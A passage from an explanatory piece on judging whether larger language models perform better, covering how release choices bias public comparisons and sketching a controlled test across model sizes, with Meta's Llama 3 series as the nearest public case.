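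Companies also choose which models to release. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5 that OpenAI renamed. A company may rename, distil or never release a disappointing large model, so public comparisons leave out some of these models, as well as any that worked well but cost too much to serve.

A controlled test would train models of several sizes on the same text, give them the same post-training, and compare them both at equal cost per task and at equal token counts. It would need to cover obscure facts, long projects and ordinary benchmarks separately, because size could matter for some and not others. Among public releases, Meta's Llama 3 models come closest, but Meta made the two smallest partly by distillation, and the series ends at 405 billion parameters, well below the sizes now in dispute.
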